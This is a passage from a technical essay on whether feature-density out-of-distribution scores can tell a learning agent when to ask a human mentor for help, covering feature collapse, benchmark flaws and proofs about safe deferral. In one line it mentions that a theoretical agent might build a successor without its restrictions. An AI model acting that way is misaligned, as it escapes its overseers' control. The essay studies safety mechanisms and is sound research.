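A classifier predicts the label from the features z alone. If it makes the best possible use of them, its average log loss is H(Y | Z), the entropy that remains in the label once z is known. If a property of the photograph does not lower this entropy, training does not push the network to encode it in z. A network that sorts vehicles into cars and trucks does not need a feature for fur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that such a network may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to have some of the features that separate trucks from cars.

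Training also tends to shrink differences between inputs that aren't needed to predict the labels. Late in training, the features of each class contract towards the class mean, which researchers call neural collapse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, strengthened this contraction with CenterLoss, an extra loss that rewards compact classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose, but the average AUROC on OOD images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence that contraction makes OOD detection worse, because the difference is small and Ray had tuned the detector on house-number images from a collection also used in the test.

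Shrinking a difference does not by itself hide a new input. Suppose a property v has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, the network multiplies it by 0.01, and a new input has v = 10. In feature space, the training data have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the new input is at 0.1, still ten standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian fitted to these features gives the new input a log density 50 below its peak, the same gap as without the shrinking.

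The density cannot detect the new input if the network multiplies v by exactly zero. It barely detects the input if the designer adds a small constant to every variance, a common way to make a covariance matrix invertible. A constant of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 0.1. The new input is then one standard deviation from the mean, which lowers its log density by only 0.5.

### When identical features are the right result

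Every useful classifier has some invariance, meaning that its features stay the same under some changes to the input, so a high density for a new input is often correct. For example, a network might learn to tell deer from badgers in photographs without snow, using features that ignore the background. A deer in snow then has the features of an ordinary deer, and the network labels it correctly. The regret is close to zero, so the low epistemic score is right. But an OOD benchmark that counts snow scenes as OOD would record a miss.

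The same network has no correct label for a wolf. If its features record only body size and facial stripes, a wolf may have the features of a deer. The density is then high and the softmax probabilities are confident, so both of DDU's scores indicate low uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* calls the first case a covariate shift, which preserves the label, and the wolf a semantic shift, which introduces a new class. Density cannot distinguish the two when the features are the same.

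A third possibility is a shortcut, a cue that predicted the label in training but isn't reliably connected to it. Suppose every badger in the training set was photographed at night and every deer during the day. A network can classify all of these photographs correctly by brightness alone. If it does, a deer photographed at night has the features of a badger, and if the network gives "badger" a probability of 0.99, its log loss on that deer is 4.6 nats.

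In the shortcut case, density fails even as a measure of Bayesian uncertainty. The training labels fit a brightness rule and a shape rule equally well. A learner that assigns the two rules equal probability gives the night-time deer a probability of one half for each label. The mutual information between the label and the rule is then 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes. Yet the deer has high density under a model fitted to the features of a single network that learned brightness. An ensemble would show the uncertainty only if some of its members had learned shape, and they may all learn brightness because it is easier.

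Harmful invariance can also occur without new classes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. The predicted label and any density computed from these activations therefore stay the same. They attributed this invariance partly to the standard classification loss, which does not require the network to use everything in the image that bears on the label. Because the researchers constructed these images, the result shows that such images are possible but not how often they occur.

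### Collapse in trained networks

Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated feature collapse by training three networks on Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, and testing them on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older networks without residual connections, the feature densities of the clothing images overlapped with those of the digits. In a ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalisation, the two sets of densities were separate.

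The comparison supports the claim that density depends on the feature map, since the density method was the same each time. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, that the ResNet preserves distances between inputs, because the three networks also differ in depth, width and several other respects. On CIFAR-10, removing spectral normalisation from a residual network only slightly reduced the density score's performance. Clothing is also very different from digits, so separating the two is an easy test.

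*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests a ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). Detecting dogs by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Dog features overlapped heavily with cat features because the three-class task did not require the network to tell them apart. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged 5% of images from the three training classes would flag only about 6.5% of the dogs.

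This network had residual connections, so residual connections alone don't prevent the overlap. The training labels matter more here. A network trained on cats and dogs has to learn the difference between them, and one trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes has to learn many more distinctions than one trained on three. This may be why DDU, trained on the full CIFAR-10, detected CIFAR-100 images much better. How well density detects a new class therefore depends on whether some training label happened to require the relevant feature, which can't be determined from the network's accuracy alone.

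Adding the softmax probabilities to the density does not help when new and familiar inputs have overlapping features. The probabilities are computed from the feature vector z, so two inputs with the same z get the same probabilities and the same value of every other score, such as entropy, computed from z.

### Detecting what is missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on a classifier's outputs respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, an animal classifier would give a photograph of a kettle low scores for every class because the kettle has no ears, legs or tail, not because the network recognised its spout. If they are right, these detectors can miss new inputs that have familiar features.

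The two explanations differ when an image contains both familiar and new objects. Suppose a wildlife photograph shows a deer with a drone hovering above it. The deer supplies the familiar features, so the score is high, and the drone may barely change it. This is harmless if the agent only has to name the animal, but it is a serious failure if the drone should change what the agent does.

The face-age experiment in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* fits the hypothesis fairly well, although its designers were testing something else. A frozen age-estimation network computed features for the APPA-REAL faces and three other sets of images. One set contained drawings, dolls, statues and animals whose faces had triggered a face detector. The other two were general photographs of objects (ImageNet) and places (Places365). The researchers measured how well the length of the feature vector alone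 separated each set from the faces, treating a shorter vector as a sign of a new input.

| Set compared with the faces | AUROC of vector length |
|---|---|
| Places | 0.917 |
| Objects | 0.903 |
| Drawings, dolls, statues and animals | 0.538 |

The photographs of places and objects produced weak features, as expected if most of the features respond to parts of faces. The drawings and dolls have such parts, and their features were about as strong as those of real faces. So vector length detects images without faces but doesn't distinguish drawn or doll faces from real ones. For places and objects, vector length did better on average than any of the fourteen uncertainty methods, the best of which reached 0.886.

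An input with weak features can score as more familiar than practically every training example. A Gaussian is densest at its centre, but in high dimensions almost none of its members are near the centre. With 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical member from the centre is about 512. If an input has nothing distinctive about it, so that its features are only half as far from the centre as usual, its squared distance is 128 and its log density is higher than that of a typical member by (512 − 128)/2, or 192.

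Something like this may be why DDU scored places and objects as more familiar than faces, but Paplhám and colleagues do not test this. A detector could flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. That would catch the blank input in the example, but not the drawings if their densities are in the normal range.

### Information that the score does not use

An input can also score as familiar even when its features differ from those of the old inputs. A density model has to account for every feature, because its training data doesn't show which ones a new input will change. A classifier trained on both old and new inputs can learn which features to use.

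Suppose the features of the training data follow a standard Gaussian, and a new class has the same distribution except that the mean of one feature is shifted by three standard deviations. A classifier that has learned which feature matters separates the two with an AUROC of 0.98, however many other features there are. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Number of features | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
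|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 0.76 |
| 512 | 0.58 |
| 2,048 | 0.54 |

The new feature adds 9 to the average squared distance in every row. With 512 features, the squared distance of an ordinary input varies by about 32 in either direction, so the added 9 is hard to detect. The features lose no information and the Gaussian is exactly the right density for the training data, so only knowledge of the new class would improve the score.

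*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* measured both kinds of failure in four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each OOD dataset, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell old images from new ones by their features. On the harder datasets even this classifier could not separate them clearly, and the researchers count the remaining error as error that no feature-based method could remove. That claim is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

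The researchers then gave the Mahalanobis method only the most useful directions in the feature space, which they chose using the OOD images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions. The best directions also depended on the OOD dataset. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for one dataset worsened detection on two others.

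The gap was even larger in the face-age experiment. A linear classifier using the frozen network's features separated the faces from the drawings, dolls, statues and animals with an AUROC of 0.983. The fourteen uncertainty methods scored between 0.480 and 0.675, and DDU scored 0.536.

Part of the 0.983 probably reflects where the images came from. The drawings and dolls came from LAION-Face, a collection of images from the web, and the same kind of classifier could also tell photographed faces in that collection from the faces in APPA-REAL, with an AUROC of 0.936. In a fairer comparison using only LAION-Face images, the classifier separated photographed faces from the rest with an AUROC of 0.956, so the features contain most of the information needed to tell them apart.

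The experiment shows that the frozen network already contained information distinguishing the new inputs from familiar ones, and that none of the fourteen methods made good use of it. It does not show exactly where the methods lost that information. Each method trained its own small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, on top of the frozen features. That network could have discarded the difference before the method computed its score, for the same reason that a classifier discards fur.

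### Test sets that contain old inputs

Some apparent misses come from mistakes in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, meaning it usually rated the "new" documents as more familiar than the old ones. The supposedly new class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

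When this mistake occurs, a supervised classifier separates the suspect class almost perfectly, because the network has learned it, while every detector that doesn't use labels scores below about 0.65. In a controlled test, checking for this pattern identified 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated benchmarks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. Balachandran also cites an earlier study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found that more than half of the images in some widely used OOD test sets showed objects from the training classes, so high density on those images is not an error.

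New classes remained harder to detect than to separate. Balachandran held out each of four document classes in turn from both training and the density model. His detector computed a Mahalanobis distance from 77 numbers that describe how a network's internal vector changes when parts of the network are switched off. A supervised classifier used the same numbers.

| Held-out class | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised classifier |
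|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.911 | 0.985 |
| Form | 0.891 | 0.967 |
| Resume | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Scientific | 0.818 | 0.959 |

The worst case was a discussion group about Macintosh hardware, in a separate experiment on text. All the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the supervised classifier reached only 0.882. The network probably did not represent some of the difference between this group and the training topics at all.

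Complete failure on new data that the features separate well seems to be uncommon on the usual benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 standard benchmark pairs on four networks for cases where the features separated the new data almost perfectly but detection was very poor. The only such pair had CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the new data. However, these results come from a single independent researcher and mostly concern one type of detector.

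### Preserving distances

The main defence against collapse is to constrain the feature map so that it cannot merge inputs that are far apart. Mukhoti and colleagues state the constraint for all pairs of inputs x and x′ as

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

where d measures distance, in pixels for the inputs and in features for the outputs. A map that satisfies both inequalities with K_L above zero is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound, sensitivity, is the one that prevents collapse. The upper bound, smoothness, prevents small changes in the input from having large effects, which would make the network less robust and could harm its accuracy on new data.

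Spectral normalisation alone gives only the upper bound, because a layer that multiplies everything by zero satisfies any cap on stretching. The lower bound comes from combining the cap with residual connections. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c, then by the triangle inequality

(1 − c) · d(x, x′) ≤ d(x + g(x), x′ + g(x′)) ≤ (1 + c) · d(x, x′)

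If the Lipschitz constant of g is at most c, and c is below 1, a residual block x + g(x) keeps at least a share 1 − c of the distance between any two inputs. This guarantee fails at c = 1 because g(x) could be −x, and the block would then map every input to zero. VGG-16 has no residual connections, so capping the Lipschitz constants of its layers cannot provide a lower bound on the distances it keeps.

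The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the shares multiply. The table gives the bounds for ten blocks.

| Constant c of each block | Smallest share of a distance kept | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

At c = 0.5, two inputs at the same pixel distance from a third may end up at feature-space distances from it that differ by a factor of about 59,000. This is the worst case, and a trained network may preserve far more distance than the bound guarantees, but that has to be shown by measurement. Setting the cap at 1 or higher gives the network more freedom to fit the data but removes the lower bound. A block usually contains two layers, and their caps multiply, so a cap of 0.7 on each layer gives c of about 0.5.

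Even a small c cannot make the whole network bi-Lipschitz if the network reduces the number of dimensions, as image classifiers do. A standard ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that a continuous map into fewer dimensions must send some pair of opposite points on the surface of the cube of all possible images to the same place. Opposite points on this surface are photographic negatives, so every such network gives at least one image, with at least one colour value at its minimum or maximum, exactly the same features as its negative. K_L is therefore zero if the constraint covers all inputs.

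That image probably looks like noise. Natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so a network could preserve distances among them while merging meaningless images. This weaker claim is reasonable, and Mukhoti and colleagues cite an analysis by Smith and colleagues (2021) to support using spectral normalisation to preserve distances. But the inputs an agent most needs to detect may not resemble the natural images on which anyone has checked this claim.

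### Close in pixels, far apart in meaning

Preserving pixel distances would be enough only if they tracked the differences that matter. In a colour photograph of skin that is 224 pixels wide and high, with values from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by 0.05 moves it a distance of about 19. Adding a dark spot of 10 by 10 pixels, which changes the values there by 0.5, moves it only about 9. The spot could be what a doctor needs to see, while the change in brightness is irrelevant.

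The bi-Lipschitz constraint keeps the features of the photographs with and without the spot at most K_U times 9 apart. Its lower bound also forces the features of the brighter photograph to differ from those of the original, although nothing about the patient has changed. The constraint therefore preserves changes in appearance more reliably than small changes in meaning. It helps most with inputs that look very different from the training data, such as images of clothing given to a network trained on digits.

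Preventing collapse has another drawback. A network that keeps more of the input has more feature directions that are irrelevant to any particular new class, and these directions hide the difference between that class and the training data from a density score, as in the table where the AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.54. Preventing collapse can therefore preserve information about the new inputs that the density score does not use. This is better than losing the information, because someone who collects examples of the new inputs can train a classifier on the same features. Until then, the density score has much the same error as it would with collapsed features.

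### Better features and known outliers

Richer features are the most promising remedy that does not require examples of the new inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues expect feature maps to improve as training data grow, and suggest that contrastive learning on very large datasets could also produce a suitable feature space. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image without using class labels, so information about fur can help the network even if no label depends on it. Another option is to include features from earlier layers, which have discarded less information. Ray's detector appended 128 numbers from a middle layer, which tend to describe texture, to the usual 512 from the last layer.

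*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* is more pessimistic and argues that larger models and datasets do not fix the mismatch between the classifier's task and the detector's. The results for vision transformers partly support this, because their features held more information than the Mahalanobis distance could use, so better features alone would not have helped that score much. The paper's strongest claim, that there is no simple fix, also depends on the aim of detecting every change of distribution. Someone who wants low regret has an easier task, because they don't need to detect the deer in snow.

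Training a detector on known outliers uses the available information much better, as the linear classifiers show, but the directions that reveal one kind of new input may be useless for another. A detector trained on drawings and dolls may recognise both and still accept a mask. An agent that asks for help only when density is low will act on the mask without asking.

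## What proofs about asking for help require of an uncertainty signal

An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot reliably avoid irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, where nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. An agent that can ask a mentor learns the answer without taking the risk, but it needs a signal for when to ask. Theorists have proved that some agents of this kind act safely and still ask less and less often. The proofs require the signal to have certain properties, and feature density has only some of them.

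### Predicting only what is known

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define KWIK learning (short for the paper's title) as a game between a learner and its environment. The environment picks a target function from a set of hypotheses that the learner knows, and then presents inputs one at a time. It may choose the inputs to be as awkward as possible. For each input, the learner either predicts the label or answers "I don't know" and sees the label, possibly with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

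- Every prediction must be within ε of the true value. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a bound fixed in advance, however long the run lasts.

If there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, the learner can keep a list of those that fit the labels so far. It predicts when they all agree and asks for a label when they disagree, and each label eliminates at least one hypothesis. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 labels, although there are 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

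In this sense, the learner can know the answer for an input far from any it has seen. In a variant of their main example, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three attributes, and the weights are unknown. The learner has seen that a road with attributes (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can therefore be certain that (100, 3, 3) costs 106, because this road is three times the first plus 97 times the second. But it cannot know the exact cost of (1, 1, 1.1), which depends on the third weight alone. The road (100, 3, 3) is about 99 units from the nearest road it has seen, while (1, 1, 1.1) is only 0.1 away. A distance score would still be a reasonable guide here if small errors are harmless, because if the third weight is between 0 and 5, the cost of (1, 1, 1.1) is between 3 and 3.5.

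With noisy labels, the learner has to ask repeatedly about the same input. Li and colleagues' learner needs (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) flips to estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε, with failure probability δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 flips.

A learner that must never be wrong can also need far more questions than one that is allowed occasional mistakes. Suppose there are n switches, and the label is "true" only if every switch in some unknown subset is on. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 switches. Most later proofs therefore tolerate some mistakes as long as they do little harm or are improbable.

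### Planning for the worst plausible world

KWIK treats all errors larger than ε alike. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 and wants to avoid disasters that its designers cannot list in advance. The agent has a probability distribution over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history of events. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

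Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. Pulling a lever earns 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, where it floods the building. Leaving it alone earns 0.6 in all three. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and pulls the lever. With β = 0.99, it considers all three and leaves the lever alone. The models' disagreement matters only because one of them predicts a bad result for an action the agent might take.

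To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and computes how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It hands over the decision if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the models and that the rewards the agent actually receives are never below some positive number. They prove three results:

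- In the long run, the agent earns at least about as much as the mentor would.
- The probability of asking approaches zero.
- For any event in a chosen complexity class, there is a β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent is never the first to cause the event. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

However, nobody can compute this agent's beliefs in a rich environment, and the results on reward and asking don't establish how fast the agent improves.

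*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds rates. Its agent also treats a large negative reward −L as possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value, a discounted average of future rewards, falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to every future reward being −L, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it always defers once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, that happens at 2%.

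The expected number of these safety deferrals is at most

(L / (1 − γ)) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior probability of the true world. With L = 99, γ = 0.9 and w = 2^(−100), the bound is about 69,000 steps over an unlimited lifetime. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, increasingly rarely, to learn what it might be missing.

Their safety theorem defines novelty by description rather than distance. A moment is novel if a short computer program that scans the history would stop at exactly that moment, such as "stop the first time the account balance is negative". A density fitted to balances would hardly change between 0 and −1, but the first negative balance is novel under this definition. If L is large enough relative to the length of the shortest description of an event, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen concede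 that the agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve something that its mentors cannot. The agent is also uncomputable and might build a successor without the same restrictions.

### Asking in proportion to disagreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the agent the simpler aim of choosing actions with the same probabilities as a mentor. The environment never resets, and the agent's actions affect what it encounters next. The agent keeps a distribution over possible mentor policies, which must include the true one. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability.

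| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swerve | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Continue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, so the agent asks with probability 0.2. If each action had the same probability under both hypotheses, the agent would never ask, even if the mentor chose at random. The rule therefore excludes noise in the mentor's behaviour, as an epistemic measure should.

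Under this rule, if the true mentor policy is among the leading hypotheses, the agent acts alone with at most the mentor's probability for each action. When it asks, the mentor chooses. If θ is the probability of asking and p the mentor's probability for an action, the total probability of that action is at most (1 + θ)p. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent's total probability of swerving is 0.24, compared with the mentor's 0.20. These factors multiply over a run, so twenty steps with θ = 0.2 give a factor of about 38. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the mentor then has at most about a 38-in-a-million chance under the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this general kind for events that would be unlikely if the mentor acted throughout. They also show that the questions quickly become rare, which matters because each step with a high chance of asking loosens the bound.

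The rule does not depend on the stakes, so the agent asks for help just as often when its hypotheses disagree about which of two identical doors to use as when they disagree about whether to brake.

### Distance from earlier answers

The three approaches so far need a list of hypotheses and a way to update it, which is impractical for most agents. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces part of this with distances. At each step the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent never sees the payoffs, only the mentor's answers.

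The main assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's answer at one input is nearly as good at a similar input:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here L is a sensitivity constant, unrelated to the L in Ebtekar and Cohen's agent. If L is 0.1 per unit of distance, an agent that copies an answer from a state 0.2 units away adds at most 0.02 to the risk of catastrophe at that step.

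Bounding the extra risk at each step is not enough. If the agent runs an extra risk of 0.02 on each of a hundred steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 13%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone cannot solve this. They divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections, with the right action in each section independent of the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, a sensitivity of 1 and a thousand questions, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. The worst possible mistake adds a risk of only 0.00005, but the chance of getting through all the steps is about 0.001%. The inputs have the same density everywhere, so density gives no indication of where to ask.

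Their solution also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor's answers well. To check the policies, it sometimes asks the mentor at random. When Hedge proposes an action, the agent looks at past inputs where it asked because the input was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest of these is too far from the current input, the agent asks again. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm each one can do.

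As the time horizon T grows, the total extra risk and the share of steps spent asking both go to zero. The 2025 paper extends this to environments where actions have irreversible effects on later states, and compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that ruins its situation therefore doesn't count as successful just because it acts as well as possible afterward.

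In that version, with n-dimensional states, the distance threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)) and the agent asks at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)). With two dimensions and a million steps, the threshold is 0.01 and the agent asks about 100,000 random questions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it makes about ten mistakes. At a sensitivity of 0.1, each mistake causes a loss of at most 0.001, so the total loss is at most about 0.01.

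### Four requirements

Together, the proofs impose four requirements on the signal:

1. It must not be low where the agent is materially wrong.
2. It must fall as the mentor answers, so that the questions are limited in number or become rare.
3. It should concern the action the agent is about to take and what is at stake, not only the input.
4. It must stay valid in the states that the agent's own choices lead to.

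Not every setting uses all four. KWIK accounts for stakes only through the error margin ε, and the imitation rule doesn't account for them at all. But there is good reason to require all four when an agent can do irreversible harm.

Feature density can miss material errors. The deer photographed at night, which a brightness rule classifies as a badger, has high density and a confident wrong label. That one prediction would make a KWIK run fail. Density also does not depend on the error tolerance ε. A user who needs errors below 0.01 instead of 0.1 should ask about more inputs, but DDU's 99% cut-off does not show how many more or which ones.

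When the mentor answers, density falls short in a less obvious way. In the earlier example, two classes are centred at 0 and 6, with a hundred training points each, and the cut-off is a log density of −4.9. Suppose the agent asks about an input at 12 and adds the answered point to the data for the second class. If the same input keeps coming back and the cut-off and feature map stay fixed, the agent has to ask about 17 times before the density passes the cut-off. If the mentor always gives the same answer, one would be enough. If the answers are as noisy as coin flips, 17 are far too few for the accuracy in the KWIK example. The number of questions depends on the shape of the fitted Gaussian, not on how much the agent has learned from the answers.

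Recomputing the cut-off after each answer makes the agent stop asking sooner, but only by lowering the cut-off for every input. After three answers at 12, more than 1% of the points lie there, so a cut-off that keeps 99% of the points above it has to drop to the log density at 12, about −10.5. The agent would then also accept an input at −4, which has a log density of −9.6, although nobody has answered a question near it. A sound rule lets an answer at one input reduce uncertainty at another only if the answer carries information about the right action there. A pseudo-count does somewhat better because it grows with each answer, but its scale is arbitrary.

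The requirement about actions and stakes is the hardest for density to meet, because an input has the same density whatever the agent is about to do. Using only the density of the class that matches the proposed action, which resembles the rule of Plaut and colleagues, would help with actions but not with stakes. An input surrounded by states where the mentor braked would then count as unfamiliar if the agent proposed to accelerate.

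For agents that act on what they remember, *SafeCommit* (2026) checks each action separately. The controller keeps a set of possible situations that fit the history at a chosen risk level, and it commits to an action only if it can certify that action as safe in every situation in the set. If no action qualifies, it may gather more information, defer, escalate or abstain. The same uncertainty about the situation can therefore block one action and allow another. A certified action may still be unsafe in a situation that the controller has left out of the set.

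Density has an advantage on states that the agent itself brings about. The fitted formula gives a value at every point in feature space, so it can flag a strange state however the agent got there. The cut-off is more fragile, because the guarantee that only 1% of ordinary inputs fall below it assumes that inputs keep coming from the training distribution. A density fitted to single inputs also ignores history. Opening a valve may be safe the first time but dangerous if it is already open, and the camera image may be identical in the two cases. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by making every model and plan depend on the full history.

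### The closest match and its conditions

The distance rule is the closest of these settings to feature density because part of its signal depends only on where earlier inputs lie. Plaut and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that an out-of-distribution score could model the nearest-neighbour distance. They also point out that the agent needs only correct distances in some representation that satisfies local generalisation, and does not need to know L or the details of that representation.

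In their example, the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is wider than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are then not similar in the sense the proof needs, although a representation that treats width as an ordinary number puts them close together. A suitable representation would separate them. Whether a given set of learned features does this depends on the task and cannot be determined from the distances between features.

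Measuring distance in features changes the assumption to

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L_f · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

where f is the feature map and L_f is a new constant. If feature collapse gives x and x′ the same features, the right-hand side is zero. The inequality then holds only if the mentor's action at x′ is exactly as good at x as the mentor's action there. When the two payoffs differ at all, no finite L_f is large enough. With the original states 5 units apart and a sensitivity of 0.1, the true extra risk could be as high as 0.5, while the distance in features would indicate a risk of zero. Merging is harmless only where answers transfer, as with the deer in snow.

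A bi-Lipschitz feature map gives a bound on L_f, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. If the map preserves at least a fraction K_L of every distance, then L_f is at most L/K_L. For ten residual blocks that each preserve at least half of every distance, K_L is about 0.001, so a sensitivity L of 0.1 gives a bound of about 100 on L_f. For a state 0.2 units away in feature space, the bound on extra risk is then about 20, which guarantees nothing because risk cannot exceed 1. The true L_f may be far smaller, but the architecture alone does not guarantee that.

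High density does not imply a short distance either. In a standard Gaussian with 512 independent features, a typical point is roughly 30 standard deviations from its nearest neighbour, even among several thousand points. A density cut-off would accept such a point as ordinary. With a sensitivity of 0.1 per standard deviation, the distance bound is about 3, which is again too large to guarantee anything. Real features vary in fewer independent directions, so the distances are shorter, but the mismatch between the two scores remains.

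On rare inputs, however, distance is clearly better than density. If the mentor has answered questions about a hundred badgers close to the new one, the distance is short whether the agent has seen a hundred deer or a million. Distance depends on how close the relevant answers are, not on their share of the data.

The number of dimensions also limits how far this theorem can support a practical agent. The table uses the 2025 paper's formulas without their constants.

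| Dimensions | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 512 | 99% | 10^1026 |

These are upper bounds for the hardest cases, so a particular agent could do much better. The agent in the proof starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could improve the bounds a lot. They list the need for exact distances as a limitation and compare it to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem. No such detector exists for the features of a trained network. A high AUROC does not meet the requirement, because the proof uses the distance at every step and AUROC is an average over inputs.

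### Assumptions about the truth

All four settings assume that the learner's hypotheses include the truth. In KWIK the truth is the target function, in Cohen and Hutter's setting it is the true world and the mentor's policy, and in the other two it is the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption about the world nearly harmless by including every world that a computer could simulate in a suitable sense, but then the agent is uncomputable. A smaller class makes the calculations possible, but then it is doubtful that the class includes the true world.

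The bar example shows what goes wrong when the target is outside the hypothesis class. Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities down to one instigator and one peacemaker, but there is a second instigator whom no hypothesis allows for. If he comes in when neither of the other two is there, the learner predicts a quiet evening without asking, because its only remaining hypothesis predicts one. Li and colleagues require a limit on the number of questions even when the target is outside the class, but they don't require accurate predictions in that case. They listed adapting KWIK to that situation as an open problem.

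Density methods have no explicit hypothesis class, which is sometimes an advantage. If the second instigator's group is unlike any the learner has seen, a density score would mark it as unknown, and the learner would ask for help even though its hypotheses agree. This protection works only if the new cause shows up in the features.

The missing assumption returns in another form when someone uses the score to decide whether to act. High density is a reason to act only if three things hold:

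- The features keep apart the states that call for different actions.
- The right action changes little between nearby points in feature space.
- The classifier has learned the right action wherever the training data are dense.

Together, these conditions play the role of the hypothesis class in the proofs, but they are harder to examine because density papers rarely state them. The first two amount to local generalisation in feature space. The last corresponds to the part of the proof by Plaut and colleagues that bounds the number of mistakes. That part requires the mentor's policy to be in a learnable class and the agent to ask questions at random in familiar states. An agent that asks only at low density never asks those questions, so it cannot find an error in a region it considers familiar.

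### Guarantees on average

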